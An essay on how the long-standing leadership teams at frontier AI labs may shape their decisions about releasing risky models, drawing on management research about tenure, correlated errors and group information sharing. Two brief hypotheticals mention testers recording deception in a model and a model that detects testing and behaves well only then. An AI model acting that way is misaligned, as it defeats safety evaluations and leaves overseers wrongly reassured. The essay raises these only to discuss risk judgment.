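# Long-Standing Leadership Teams and Decisions About Risk at Frontier AI Labs

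## Who leads the frontier labs and which decisions are at stake

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The three largest are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At each, a small group of executives, the top management team, decides which models to build and when to release them. These teams vary widely in how long their members have worked together. All seven of Anthropic's founders still work there, compared with three of OpenAI's eleven. Google DeepMind changed its chief executive in August 2026. At xAI, Elon Musk's lab, nearly all the founders have left.

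There are two views of how years of working together affect a leadership team's decisions about risk. One is that the team judges risk better, because its members know whose warnings to take seriously and can be patient, since they expect to be around for the consequences. The other is that its judgment gets worse, because members stop asking questions they settled long ago and interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe, and the colleagues who disagreed have probably left. Both can be true of one team, since its members may trust each other enough to hear bad news and still misread it in the same way.

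A leadership team's judgment is "better" here if the team looks for the evidence it could obtain and weighs it without favoring its own plans. The outcome of a decision is poor evidence of the judgment behind it, because a lab can release a dangerous model and be lucky, or hold back a harmless one for good reasons. Outsiders rarely see how a team handles evidence, so much of the argument rests on visible facts such as who joined and who left.

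### The founders who stayed and the founders who left

Published lists of Anthropic's founders differ, usually over whether to include Ben Mann, who co-leads the company's experimental arm and has been there since the founding in January 2021. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic counts seven founders, including Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president). Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, lists the other five from the same filing as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that people often call Mann a co-founder, and it had called him one twelve days before filing, but it leaves him out of the founders' entity that will hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote.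 Mann and the seven listed founders are all still at Anthropic, so the dispute does not affect the point about retention.

The seven have also been colleagues for longer than Anthropic has existed. All of them left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Information's organization chart of Anthropic, last updated in May 2026.

Sources disagree on how many of OpenAI's eleven founders remain. In the spring of 2026, The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* put the number at two, while other reports early that year put it at three. The lower figure seems to date from 2024, when the technology writer M.G. Siegler counted two while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was on leave. Brockman has since returned, which makes three with Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba. Altman and Brockman were still speaking for the company together at the end of November,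 when they called on AI labs to agree limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Apart from those three, OpenAI's leadership has turned over quickly. More than a dozen senior people had recently left by late August 2026, including Altman's chief deputy and the heads of operations, revenue and marketing, according to *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Leaders who stay at a company for a long time can also change jobs and working relationships, and Brockman's role has changed more than once. He lost most of his management duties in 2019, when Altman became chief executive, but by August 2026 the infrastructure and product teams reported to him. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter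 *AI: Reset to Zero*, describes him as running the company day to day.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 but is staying with the company (Bonk, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*). By November, The News International was calling Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher, the lab's chief. Legg was still DeepMind's chief AGI scientist in 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

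xAI started in 2023 with twelve founders, counting Musk. One of them, the engineer Kyle Kosic, left after thirteen months for OpenAI, and most of the others had followed him out by the spring of 2026. The Chinese lab DeepSeek is a different case again, since a single person, the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, founded it and runs it.

| Lab | Head, December 2026 | Founders at the start | Founders remaining | Years the remaining founders have worked together |
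|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 7 (2021) | 7 | Nearly 6, plus earlier years at OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 11 (2015) | 3 | About 11, with a break for Brockman in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | 3 (2010) | 2, counting Legg as of 2025; neither is chief executive | About 16 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 12 (2023) | Musk, and few or none of the others | Little or none |
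| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | 1 (2023) | 1 | Not applicable |

Founders make up only part of each lab's leadership team. The Information's chart lists 64 people with power at Anthropic, out of roughly 3,000 employees, and in May 2026 only two of Anthropic's seven board members were founders. The table is best read as describing each lab's longest-serving leaders.

### Tenure, cohesion and homogeneity

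Writers on leadership often conflate three properties of a team. Team tenure is the average time its members have worked together, as distinct from their age or their years in the company. Cohesion is how strongly they are attached to each other and to the team. Homogeneity is how similar they are in background, training, former employers or beliefs.

Tenure, cohesion and homogeneity tend to grow together in real companies, but a board can have any one of them without the other two. A board of four engineers from the same university and the same previous employer who met last week is homogeneous, but its members have almost no tenure and have had no time to become attached. If a lawyer, a chemist, an accountant and a retired naval officer have met every month for twelve years and cannot stand one another, their board has long tenure but little cohesion or homogeneity. Four people from unrelated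 fields who became close by getting through a bad emergency in their first year have high cohesion after very little time. A study that finds an effect of tenure has therefore not yet found an effect of cohesion or homogeneity.

A team's measured tenure also depends on whether one counts years in the company or years together. A hypothetical team of seven founders who have all worked together for six years averages six on both measures. A second team has three founders with eleven years together and three executives who all arrived a year ago. Its average time in the company is also six years, (3 × 11 + 3 × 1) ÷ 6. But only three of its fifteen pairs share eleven years, and the other twelve share one, so its average time together is three years, (3 × 11 + 12 × 1) ÷ 15. A researcher who used years in the company would rate the two teams equally long-standing, while one who used years together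 would rate the first twice as long-standing. Neither average would show that the second team is split between long-serving founders and recent arrivals. The first team resembles Anthropic's founders, and the second is closer to OpenAI in late 2026.

Tenure is by far the easiest of the three properties to establish from outside. Researchers usually measure cohesion by asking members to rate their attachment to the team, and no such ratings have been published for the leaders of a frontier lab. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL, calls Anthropic's founders a "tight-knit crew". That is a fair journalistic impression and fits with seven people staying for six years, but people also stay for money, for influence or because they believe in the work.

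### Safety-critical decisions and who takes them

A safety-critical judgment is a decision under uncertainty in which an error could cause severe harm. At a frontier lab the main ones are:

- whether to release a model, and to whom
- whether a model has met a risk threshold, the level of capability or danger at which the lab's own policy demands stronger safeguards
- whether to restrict or delay a model, including one still in training.

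The decision to release a model is the most visible of these. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo harm the model has already done. If a lab publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), as DeepSeek does, it cannot recall the model.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Another team could have looked at the same tests and waited for firmer proof before applying them.

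Patience should show most clearly in decisions about whether to delay a model. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019 out of concern about misuse. Two of Anthropic's founders had therefore faced this kind of choice before starting the company, since Dario Amodei helped create GPT-2 and Jack Clark ran OpenAI's policy work at the time. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). Anthropic's position on slowing down is more conditional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that it will not pace frontier development on its own and wants the whole industry to do so.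 On that reading, Anthropic, which has the more stable founding team, is less willing than OpenAI to slow down alone. This is weak evidence about patience, because a prospectus is written for investors and a company may slow down either because it judged a danger well or because it let the danger grow.

The three largest labs differ in who has the formal power to make these decisions. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on thresholds and safeguards. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from shareholders that can elect a majority of the board. Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish that same month, so the post passed from one co-founder to another, and the two people making the decisions were both co-founders.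 Anthropic has since revised the policy. Its board now also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom is a founder.

OpenAI set out its procedure in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders, then decides or names someone else to decide. A committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees the process and can reverse the decision or delay a release. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and a director from outside the management team, has chaired the committee since 2024.

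At Google DeepMind the decision is more collective and harder to attribute to any one person. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, councils within Google DeepMind and Google review and approve the response when a model reaches a warning level. Legg led one of them, the AGI Safety Council, in 2025. But Google owns the lab, and the lab's founders never had the final say that founders of an independent company can have.

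These procedures show who must sign, but they reveal much less about who persuades whom beforehand. A founder with no formal role may have more influence in those discussions than a committee member who sees the file at the end.

### Upper echelons theory

Management researchers faced the same difficulty long before AI labs existed. Their usual way around it comes from *Upper Echelons* (1984), in which Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued that a company's strategy and results partly reflect the experience and values of its top executives. They reasoned that executives face far more information than anyone can take in, so their experience and values affect where they look, what they notice there, and how they interpret it. By the time executives make a choice, they have dropped most of the possibilities without considering them.

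Suppose testers record deception in two out of a hundred runs of a new model. An executive who came up through computer security may see a weakness that an attacker will eventually find, while a colleague who has spent years training models may see a quirk of the test, and neither is being careless. If the two have worked together for ten years, they may well interpret the result the same way, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether one had learned from the other or both had stopped examining such results closely.

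Hambrick and Mason would have preferred to study executives' beliefs and values directly, but for practical reasons they used age, education, career path and time in post. Senior executives rarely agree to take psychological tests, whereas anyone can look up dates and degrees, and two researchers will record them the same way. Some of these facts, including tenure, also have no obvious psychological equivalent. Hambrick and Mason accepted that these measures are noisy, since people with identical careers can think quite differently.

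They also proposed, for others to test, that homogeneous teams decide faster and should be more profitable in stable conditions, while varied teams should be more profitable in turbulent ones. AI development is very turbulent, but this conjecture about profit doesn't show that a founding team from a single employer will handle risk badly. A team could be badly placed to make money in a changing market and still be good at noticing danger, or the reverse.

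The main objection to this research, which Barbara Lawrence made in *The Black Box of Organizational Demography* (1997), is that researchers tend to assume the process connecting tenure to a result, such as better communication or greater agreement, without measuring it. Long tenure might reflect trust or complacency. It might also result from success, because boards rarely break up a successful team and people rarely leave one. Anthropic's founders may have stayed together partly because the company did well.

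Hambrick revised the theory in 2007 and added two conditions. Leaders' characteristics should matter more when leaders have wide latitude, and when the demands on them are so heavy that they fall back on what they already know. Both conditions seem to hold at frontier labs, where executives write many of their own safety rules and work under intense competition. That is a reason to take the theory seriously here, though a weaker one than direct evidence. Researchers developed and tested the theory mainly on established companies, to explain strategy and financial performance. Five labs are also far too few for the statistical comparisons this research depends on, so evidence on how years together affect a team has to come from other industries.

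## What years together do to a team's attention and results

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of engineers. In the mid-1970s, MIT management researchers Katz and Allen recorded who talked to whom in the research laboratory of a large American corporation, and compared teams whose members had worked together for a few months with teams that had been together for up to 13 years. They reported in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980) that the longest-standing teams talked less, both to outsiders and among themselves, and that managers rated them lower. Later studies of chief executives also found that performance often declines with time in the job, though researchers disagree about when the decline starts.

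### How a stable team stops hearing news

*Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity* (Katz, 1982) describes how people change when they stay in one job for a long time. They first learn how things work and what their colleagues expect. Once they feel accepted, they focus on getting things done, and are then most open to new ideas. Eventually the job holds few surprises and they settle into habits. They tend to be quite satisfied at this stage, which makes the change hard for them to notice.

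A team settles into habits in the same way, and its members reinforce them in each other. Each person becomes the expert on one part of the work, and everyone knows roughly what the others will say, so they discuss less. The team has also defended its approach many times and grown attached to it. Members may never reconsider an option they rejected early on, even when changed circumstances have made it workable. Suppose a lab's founders decided in their first year that a certain way of isolating models was too expensive. Five years later it may cost a tenth as much, but the founders remember the question as closed, and only a newcomer is likely to raise it.

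The longer a team works together, the less outside information it gets. People prefer to talk to those who agree with them, and after years on a team, those are mostly their teammates. If unwelcome news does get through, members are practiced at explaining it away. Hearing fewer outside views makes the team's own view seem more obvious, so members see even less reason to ask anyone else. Engineers call the result "not invented here" syndrome, the belief that outsiders are too far behind to produce anything the team needs.

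Much of this account is interpretation. Katz and Allen logged conversations and collected ratings, but they did not observe anyone dismissing an idea.

### Fifty project groups in one laboratory

*The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) gives the fullest report of the study. The laboratory employed 345 engineers and scientists, each belonging to only one of 61 project groups. Katz used the 50 groups for which he had the age and tenure of more than three-quarters of the members. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, staff listed the people they had spoken to about work and how often. The response rate was 93%, and both people reported the conversation for 68% of the contacts within the laboratory.

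Nine senior managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew, considering schedule, budget, innovativeness, adaptability and cooperation with the rest of the company. An average of 4.7 managers rated each project, and they largely agreed. They did not know that the study was about tenure, and when the researchers asked afterwards, none could easily say which teams had been together longest.

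Katz measured team tenure by averaging how long each member had belonged to the group. Katz and Allen then divided the 50 groups into five bands of ten:

| Average years in the group | Mean rating (out of 7) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 | 4.87 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 or more | 4.07 | 0.52 |

Groups performed best at roughly two to four years of tenure and clearly worse from five years on. The ten longest-standing groups did slightly worse than the newest ones, and more uniformly so, since managers rated none of the ten above average. By these figures, though, the five tenure bands account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. The rest is among groups of similar tenure.

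Katz and Allen also smoothed the data and fitted a curve to it:

performance = 4.89 × T^0.27 × e^(−0.10T)

T is the group's average tenure in years. They interpreted the rising term, T^0.27, as team-building, which helps a lot at first and then less and less. The falling term, e^(−0.10T), is a loss of about 10% a year that begins on the first day. The curve peaks where the gain and the loss balance, at 0.27 ÷ 0.10 = 2.7 years. On this interpretation, a team can keep getting better at working together while its overall performance falls. The curve explains over 80% of the variance in the smoothed data, but smoothing removes most of the differences between individual groups, so the figure greatly overstates how much tenure mattered.

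The loss seems to have come from reduced communication. In the conversation logs, members of the oldest groups had less contact with each other, with other divisions such as marketing and manufacturing, and with professionals outside the company. Their contact with other engineers in the laboratory and with suppliers did not decline strongly. The researchers had expected older groups to talk among themselves more.

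The contact that fell most was the kind each group's work most needed. Among groups that had been together longer, research groups spoke less to the outside specialists they depend on, development groups had less contact with marketing and manufacturing, and members of technical-service groups talked less among themselves. When Katz controlled for these contacts, tenure no longer had a statistically significant relationship with performance, as one would expect if lost contact caused the decline. But he had only 12 research groups, 21 development groups and 17 technical-service groups, so he could easily have missed a remaining effect.

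The oldest groups also didn't think they needed outside information any less than other groups did. They and the other groups gave Katz similar answers about how fast their technology was changing and how much their work depended on other people.

### Team tenure, age and time in the company

Long-standing teams tend to have older members who have been with the company longer, so age or company tenure could have caused the low ratings. Katz checked this with regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Adding team tenure improved a prediction of the ratings based on age and company tenure, but adding age or company tenure did not improve a prediction that already included team tenure.

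Katz and Allen did a similar test on the 30 groups that averaged at least two and a half years together. The correlation between team tenure and performance was −0.39, and it was still −0.28 holding age constant and −0.33 holding company tenure constant. The correlation between company tenure and performance was −0.23, but it became +0.20 when they held team tenure constant. The positive figure is not statistically significant, but it suggests that long-serving employees did well enough if they had not spent all those years in the same group.

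The company evidently did not think the engineers in the oldest groups were less able, which counts against another possible explanation for those groups' results. When Katz checked about five years later, 13% of the engineers from the oldest groups had risen to manage laboratories or parts of them, compared with 15% from groups in the middle of the range. On a separate promotion ladder for technical experts, the oldest groups did better, with 19% against 12%.

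A more serious weakness, which Katz acknowledged, is that he compared different groups at one time instead of following the same groups over the years. The oldest groups may have been working on problems with few good ideas left to try, which could have lowered their ratings and made them less inclined to talk. The rise and fall is better established than the five-year mark, because earlier studies of research teams found the same pattern but put the peak at different times. Herbert Shepard found it at about 16 months in 1956, and Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews found it at about four years a decade later.

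### Old teams that still did well

Katz and Allen later collected data from more companies and found that the decline was avoidable. Katz reported early results from over 200 project groups in twelve technology organizations. About 50 of the groups had been together for more than five years, and many of these performed well. Katz (1983), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses*, then analyzed 71 groups in ten companies. Twenty-five had averaged five years or more together, and their ratings covered much the same range as those of newer groups.

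Managers in the 1983 study rated each group against what they expected of it, so an old group could get a good rating for mediocre work if managers had already lowered their expectations. In the original laboratory, managers had rated performance in absolute terms. The 1983 study weakens the claim that old teams always decline, but it cannot show that they do as well as younger ones.

The successful old groups differed from the others mainly in how their members saw the manager. In groups with less than five years together, performance was higher where members found the work challenging. In older groups that relationship disappeared, and those with more autonomy and variety in their work did worse. Older groups did better when members thought their manager set clear goals, checked progress, handled conflict and insisted on high standards. In the larger set of companies, managers who shared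 decisions most widely were less effective with old groups. Members may think better of their manager because their group is successful, which could explain some of the link between their views and performance.

This is awkward for founding teams because the chief executive is usually one of the longest-serving members, whereas a project manager stands above the team and can be replaced. Other founders may also accept less direction from a colleague of ten years than engineers accept from a boss. If Katz's finding applies to founders, a founding team needs someone to set it demanding goals and check whether it meets them, and the board is the obvious candidate.

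### Executive teams and chief executives

Executives choose goals, which engineers on a project seldom do, so Finkelstein and Hambrick (1989) looked for the effects of tenure in companies' strategies. Their working paper, *Top Management Team Tenure and Organizational Outcomes*, became a journal article in 1990. They studied 100 organizations in the computer, chemical and natural gas distribution industries, and measured strategy by how each used its resources, for example on research, advertising and equipment.

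Organizations with long-serving top teams changed their strategies less, and both their strategies and their financial results were closer to the industry norm. The pattern was strongest where executives had the most freedom to choose, as upper echelons theory predicts.

Persistence and conformity could have opposite effects on decisions about risk. A long-standing team that adopted careful testing in its first year may keep it up when money gets tight or the public loses interest. But if the team also drifts toward industry norms, its testing may end up about as careful as its rivals'. Anthropic's preference for slowing down only if the whole industry does would fit that drift. It would fit equally well with a calculation that pausing alone just hands the lead to somebody else, and a brand-new team could make the same calculation.

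Experience seems to help leaders in stable industries and hurt them in fast-changing ones. Henderson, Miller and Hambrick (2006), in *How quickly do CEOs become obsolete?*, followed 98 chief executives in branded foods, a fairly stable industry, and 228 in computers. In food companies, performance improved steadily the longer the chief stayed, declining only for the few who stayed more than 10 to 15 years. In computer companies, performance was best when chiefs started and declined steadily from there.

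The study's explanation is that chief executives arrive with a fairly fixed idea of how the business works and rarely change it much. They can still learn within that idea, but only if what worked last year will work next year. In the computer industry, on this account, the idea went out of date faster than chief executives could learn. The study measured company performance but not beliefs, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It also doesn't explain why Katz's project groups improved for about two years before they declined. One possible reason for the difference is that a new chief executive usually takes over a working organization and has less to gain from team-building than a new project group does.

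Later research on larger samples has mostly found an inverted U, with results improving early in a leader's tenure and declining later. *All good things come to an end* (Limbach, Schmid and Scholz, 2015) covers 3,064 pairings of a chief executive with a company between 1998 and 2011, all at US firms in the S&P 1500 share index. It compares each company's market value with the book value of its assets. On average, this ratio rose during the chief executive's first 11 or 12 years and then fell. The effect was modest, with company value rising by about 5% before the turning point and falling by about the same amount over an equal period afterwards. In faster-changing industries, the turning point came an estimated three to six years earlier.

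They also looked at sudden deaths of chief executives, because these have little to do with how the company is doing. Share prices tended to fall when the chief had served for less than 12 years and to rise when the chief had served for longer. Investors seem to have thought that some long-serving chiefs had stayed too long.

*CEO Tenure And Company Invention Under Differing Levels of Technological Dynamism* reports a similar pattern in biopharmaceutical companies, whose inventive activity first rose and then fell the longer a chief executive stayed in office. When technology was changing quickly, companies with newer chief executives invented more. The studies agree that the decline starts earlier when change is fast, but their estimates of when it starts range from the first day in office to well into a second decade.

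### Survivorship and the choice of outcomes

A study that compares new chief executives with experienced ones could mistake the effect of dismissals for the benefit of experience. Suppose that half of all new chief executives are good, half are poor, and none of them ever improves or gets worse. If boards dismiss the poor ones after four years, the average performance of those still in office jumps in the fifth year.

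Olson (2015), in *CEO-Firm Match Quality and Firm Performance*, found signs of this kind of selection among American chief executives. Shares of companies whose chief served for eight years returned an estimated 0.92% a month over the chief's whole time in office, compared with 0.12% for chiefs who served for four. The gap was already present in the chiefs' 24th month, when the estimated return was 1.19% for those who would go on to complete eight years and 0.12% for those who would leave after four.

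Olson concludes that boards keep the chief executives who suit the company. Luck could also explain some of the pattern, since a chief executive who happens to start in a good market may find it easier to keep the job. Either way, long service is partly a result of good performance.

This kind of selection makes long tenure look better than it is, so it cannot easily explain why performance declines. Selection in the other direction could explain it, if the best chiefs leave for larger companies while mediocre ones become too powerful to remove. Limbach and colleagues tested for this by restricting their sample to the largest companies, whose chiefs have few bigger jobs to move to, and by comparing the same chief at the same company in different years. The hump remained in both tests, and also when they left out founders, who were associated with higher company value than other chiefs.

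Selection effects are much harder to rule out with frontier labs. If success helps keep founders together, most observable stable teams will be at successful labs. No one can compare Anthropic's founders with a similar group that stayed together while its lab failed, because that lab would not be on a list of frontier labs.

These studies also measured performance rather than decisions about risk. Katz's managers considered schedule and budget, so they might have given a lower rating to a group that delayed a product to run more safety tests. A company's market value can rise because its chief took a reckless gamble that paid off. Long tenure can also affect safety differently from commercial performance. The US Navy's reactor program, for example, has had very long-serving leaders and a good safety record.

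The findings about communication probably apply to frontier AI labs better than the findings about performance. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to hear about new attacks, failed tests and other labs' mistakes. If working together for years reduces a team's contact with the people who bring such news, its release decisions will suffer, even if the company's shares are doing well.

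### The labs' founders on these curves

Anthropic's founders are past the peak of Katz and Allen's curve of team performance over time. The formula gives a performance score of 4.88 at the peak and 4.35 at six years, and the second figure would be lower if it included the founders' time together at OpenAI. OpenAI's three remaining founders have worked together for about 11 years. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have worked together at DeepMind for about 16 years, longer than any group in the original study.

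However, the curve describes whole groups, and founders are only part of a lab's leadership. If Anthropic's seven founders, with six years each, ran the company with seven executives who had two years each, the average tenure would be four years, which is in the range where Katz's groups did well. That average would not show the split between the long-serving founders and the newer executives.

It is unclear how much a mix of tenures matters. Katz and Allen at first found that groups performed best when their members' tenures had a standard deviation of about three years, which suggested that some turnover is better than none or a great deal. Katz later noticed that groups with longer average tenures also tended to have a wider spread. When he measured the spread relative to the average, he found no clear relationship with performance.

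Studies of chief executives lead to different conclusions about the same people. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic for nearly six years, and Sam Altman has led OpenAI for about seven. Both would still be improving on the average curve that Limbach and colleagues estimated. If AI counts as a fast-changing industry and the turning point comes three to six years sooner, both are close to it or already past it. If AI resembles the computer industry that Henderson and colleagues studied, both have been declining since they started. Koray Kavukcuoglu is near the beginning of either curve despite many years at DeepMind, because time as chief executive mattered more in Limbach's data than time in the company.

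Katz's explanation applies to a lab only if its leaders depend on conversation for their news, as engineers did in the 1970s. Katz cites earlier work by Allen in which only about 11% of the ideas that reached engineering projects came from written sources. AI researchers publish a great deal online, and a lab's leaders can read its testers' reports. But no executive can read everything, and they still rely on other people to tell them which results to worry about.

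Executives also talk to far more outsiders than most engineers do, including investors, customers and officials. But Katz's argument is about contact with people who challenge the team's assumptions, and a founder could meet outsiders every day without being challenged much. A leadership team might need only one member who keeps up with outside research and explains it to the rest. Katz called such people gatekeepers, and none of the five oldest development groups had one. Nobody has published a record of whom a frontier lab's leaders consult about risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders' contacts have narrowed.

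Fast technical change could make the effects of long tenure worse or better. Knowledge goes out of date sooner, and Katz expected isolation to do more harm in fast-changing fields than in routine work. But people settle into habits as their work becomes familiar, and Katz thought new technology, rapid growth and strong competition could delay this. Anthropic's founders still run the company, which has grown from a small research company to about 3,000 employees and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Their jobs have changed so much that six years may overstate how settled they are. The groups in the laboratory Katz studied, by contrast, had mostly spent years on the same kind of problem, such as how to form fibers.

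Still, his oldest groups believed their technology was changing as fast as everyone else's, and that belief did not keep them talking to outsiders. A founder who takes a new job alongside the same six colleagues has new problems to learn about, but already knows what those colleagues will say about them.

Katz recommended regularly adding new members to the team itself, because they bring fresh ideas and question old ones. AI labs' constant hiring is the best reason to think that the curves exaggerate the problem, but a lab can hire a thousand researchers a year without changing who takes part in its founders' decisions about releases.

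Katz found that how much individual engineers talked to others depended on their group's average tenure and hardly at all on their own. Engineers who had joined a long-tenured group fairly recently communicated about as little as its veterans did. New executives at a founder-led lab could also come to talk less to others, especially if the founders chose them for fitting in.

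## Shared backgrounds and shared errors

People who trained in the same place can make the same mistakes from their first day as colleagues, because they use the same methods, remember the same past failures, and often had the same teachers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

Suppose a lab's seven leaders all learned to judge a model's safety from the same standard tests. If a new model can detect when it is being tested and behaves well only then, its results will wrongly reassure all seven. Each leader would make this mistake even when judging alone, with no one to give in to, so it would not be groupthink, Irving Janis's term for a group's pursuit of agreement at the expense of weighing alternatives.

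Statisticians call shared mistakes correlated errors. These errors matter for safety because, as Rae and Alexander note in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, safety analysts give combined judgments more weight than a single expert's. The extra weight is justified only to the extent that the experts could have been wrong in different ways.

### The effective number of judges

When several people each estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, each estimate equals the true figure plus an error. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so averaging them cancels out much of the error. Variance, the average squared error, measures how much error remains. If each person's error has variance σ², the error in the average of n estimates has variance σ²/n.

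Correlated errors cancel out less. The correlation between any two people's errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two always make the same error. With correlation r between every pair, the average has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Dividing σ² by this gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of fully independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

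effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose that r is 0.6 for every pair among a lab's seven founders. They then count as 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.6), or 1.52 independent judges. Adding an eighth person who has the same r with each of them raises this only to 1.54. The figure will never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, however many more such people the lab adds.

Now suppose the eighth person is an outsider who is as accurate as each founder but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If all eight opinions count equally, the effective number rises to 1.93. The best weights, about 40% for the outsider and just under 9% for each founder, raise it to 2.52, which is one more than the founders' 1.52. A lab that gave this outsider one vote in eight would get less than half of the possible benefit.

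The size of the benefit depends heavily on r, and nobody has published an estimate of r for the leaders of a frontier lab. These figures are also illustrative:

| Correlation between errors (r) | Seven founders | With an eighth like them | With an outsider, equal weights | With an outsider, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.90 | 4.18 |
| 0.4 | 2.06 | 2.11 | 2.58 | 3.06 |
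| 0.6 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2.09 |

If the correlation between members' errors is even 0.2, the team is equivalent to fewer than half as many independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources can be much less informative than independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

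The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate. Real outsiders may know less about a lab's models than its founders do, but their estimates can be much less accurate and still help. In the example with r = 0.6, an outsider whose typical error was three times a founder's would still slightly improve the simple average of all eight, provided the outsider's errors were unrelated to the founders'. Unequal accuracy can also work against averaging. If one founder is far better than the others at judging a certain danger, and the team knows who that is, it may do best to follow that founder.

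The formula also assumes that the judges have no common bias. If all seven founders always underrate a danger by the same amount, averaging their views does not reduce that error. A shared bias as large as one founder's typical random error would make the seven together less accurate than a single unbiased person. The formula would still give 1.52, because it includes only errors that vary from one question to the next.

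Unequal correlations, where some pairs of founders think more alike than others, are less of a problem because the formula still works for a simple average, with r as the mean over all pairs. But r can differ by topic. Two physicists may make similar mistakes about how models improve with scale and quite different ones about how a government will react.

### What groups discuss and what they leave out

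Leadership teams usually discuss their opinions rather than average them. In a discussion, one person with a crucial fact could change everyone's mind, so a lone outsider could be worth far more than the formula suggests, but only if the group hears the fact and takes it seriously.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested how well groups pool information that only some members have. They asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two each had four good and four bad. The remaining points were neutral.

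In 18 of the groups, every member read all the information about the candidates, and 83% of these groups chose the best one. In another 38 groups, the members had the same information between them, but each member read only two of the best candidate's eight good points, along with all four bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose that candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can tell which option is best without learning what the others know.

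The students knew their information might be incomplete and might differ from what others had read. Even so, discussion tended to strengthen their initial views. In one version of the experiment, the partial descriptions favored a weaker candidate, whose support rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Members also came away remembering more of the winner's good points, although most had read those points beforehand.

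Stasser and Titus offered two reasons. People argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact that many people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a seven-person team has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact that they know. A fact known to all seven then has a 92% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^7), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People with the same training share more facts, so they may spend a long meeting telling each other what they already know.

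Later studies also found that groups discuss information more when everyone already knows it. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Across the hidden-profile studies, the correlation between whether everyone knew a piece of information and how much the group discussed it was 0.69. On questions with no demonstrably right answer it was 0.86, though that figure comes from only four studies. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is often closer to that kind of question.

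Teams tended to perform better when they discussed more of the information that only one member had, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was weaker, at 0.32, for how broadly teams shared information in general. Sharing seems to benefit business results less than the quality of decisions, since the correlation was only 0.21 for objective measures such as profit and market growth.

Similar members shared somewhat more information (0.22). This favors teams with a common background, since they may speak more freely, but they also have fewer different things to say. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch point out that teams tend to share less information when they have the most to gain from sharing it.

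Experienced decision-makers do no better than students at these tasks. In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021), 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations did a hidden-profile task in groups of three. Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate. Eight other board members had earlier been shown all the information, and all eight chose that candidate.

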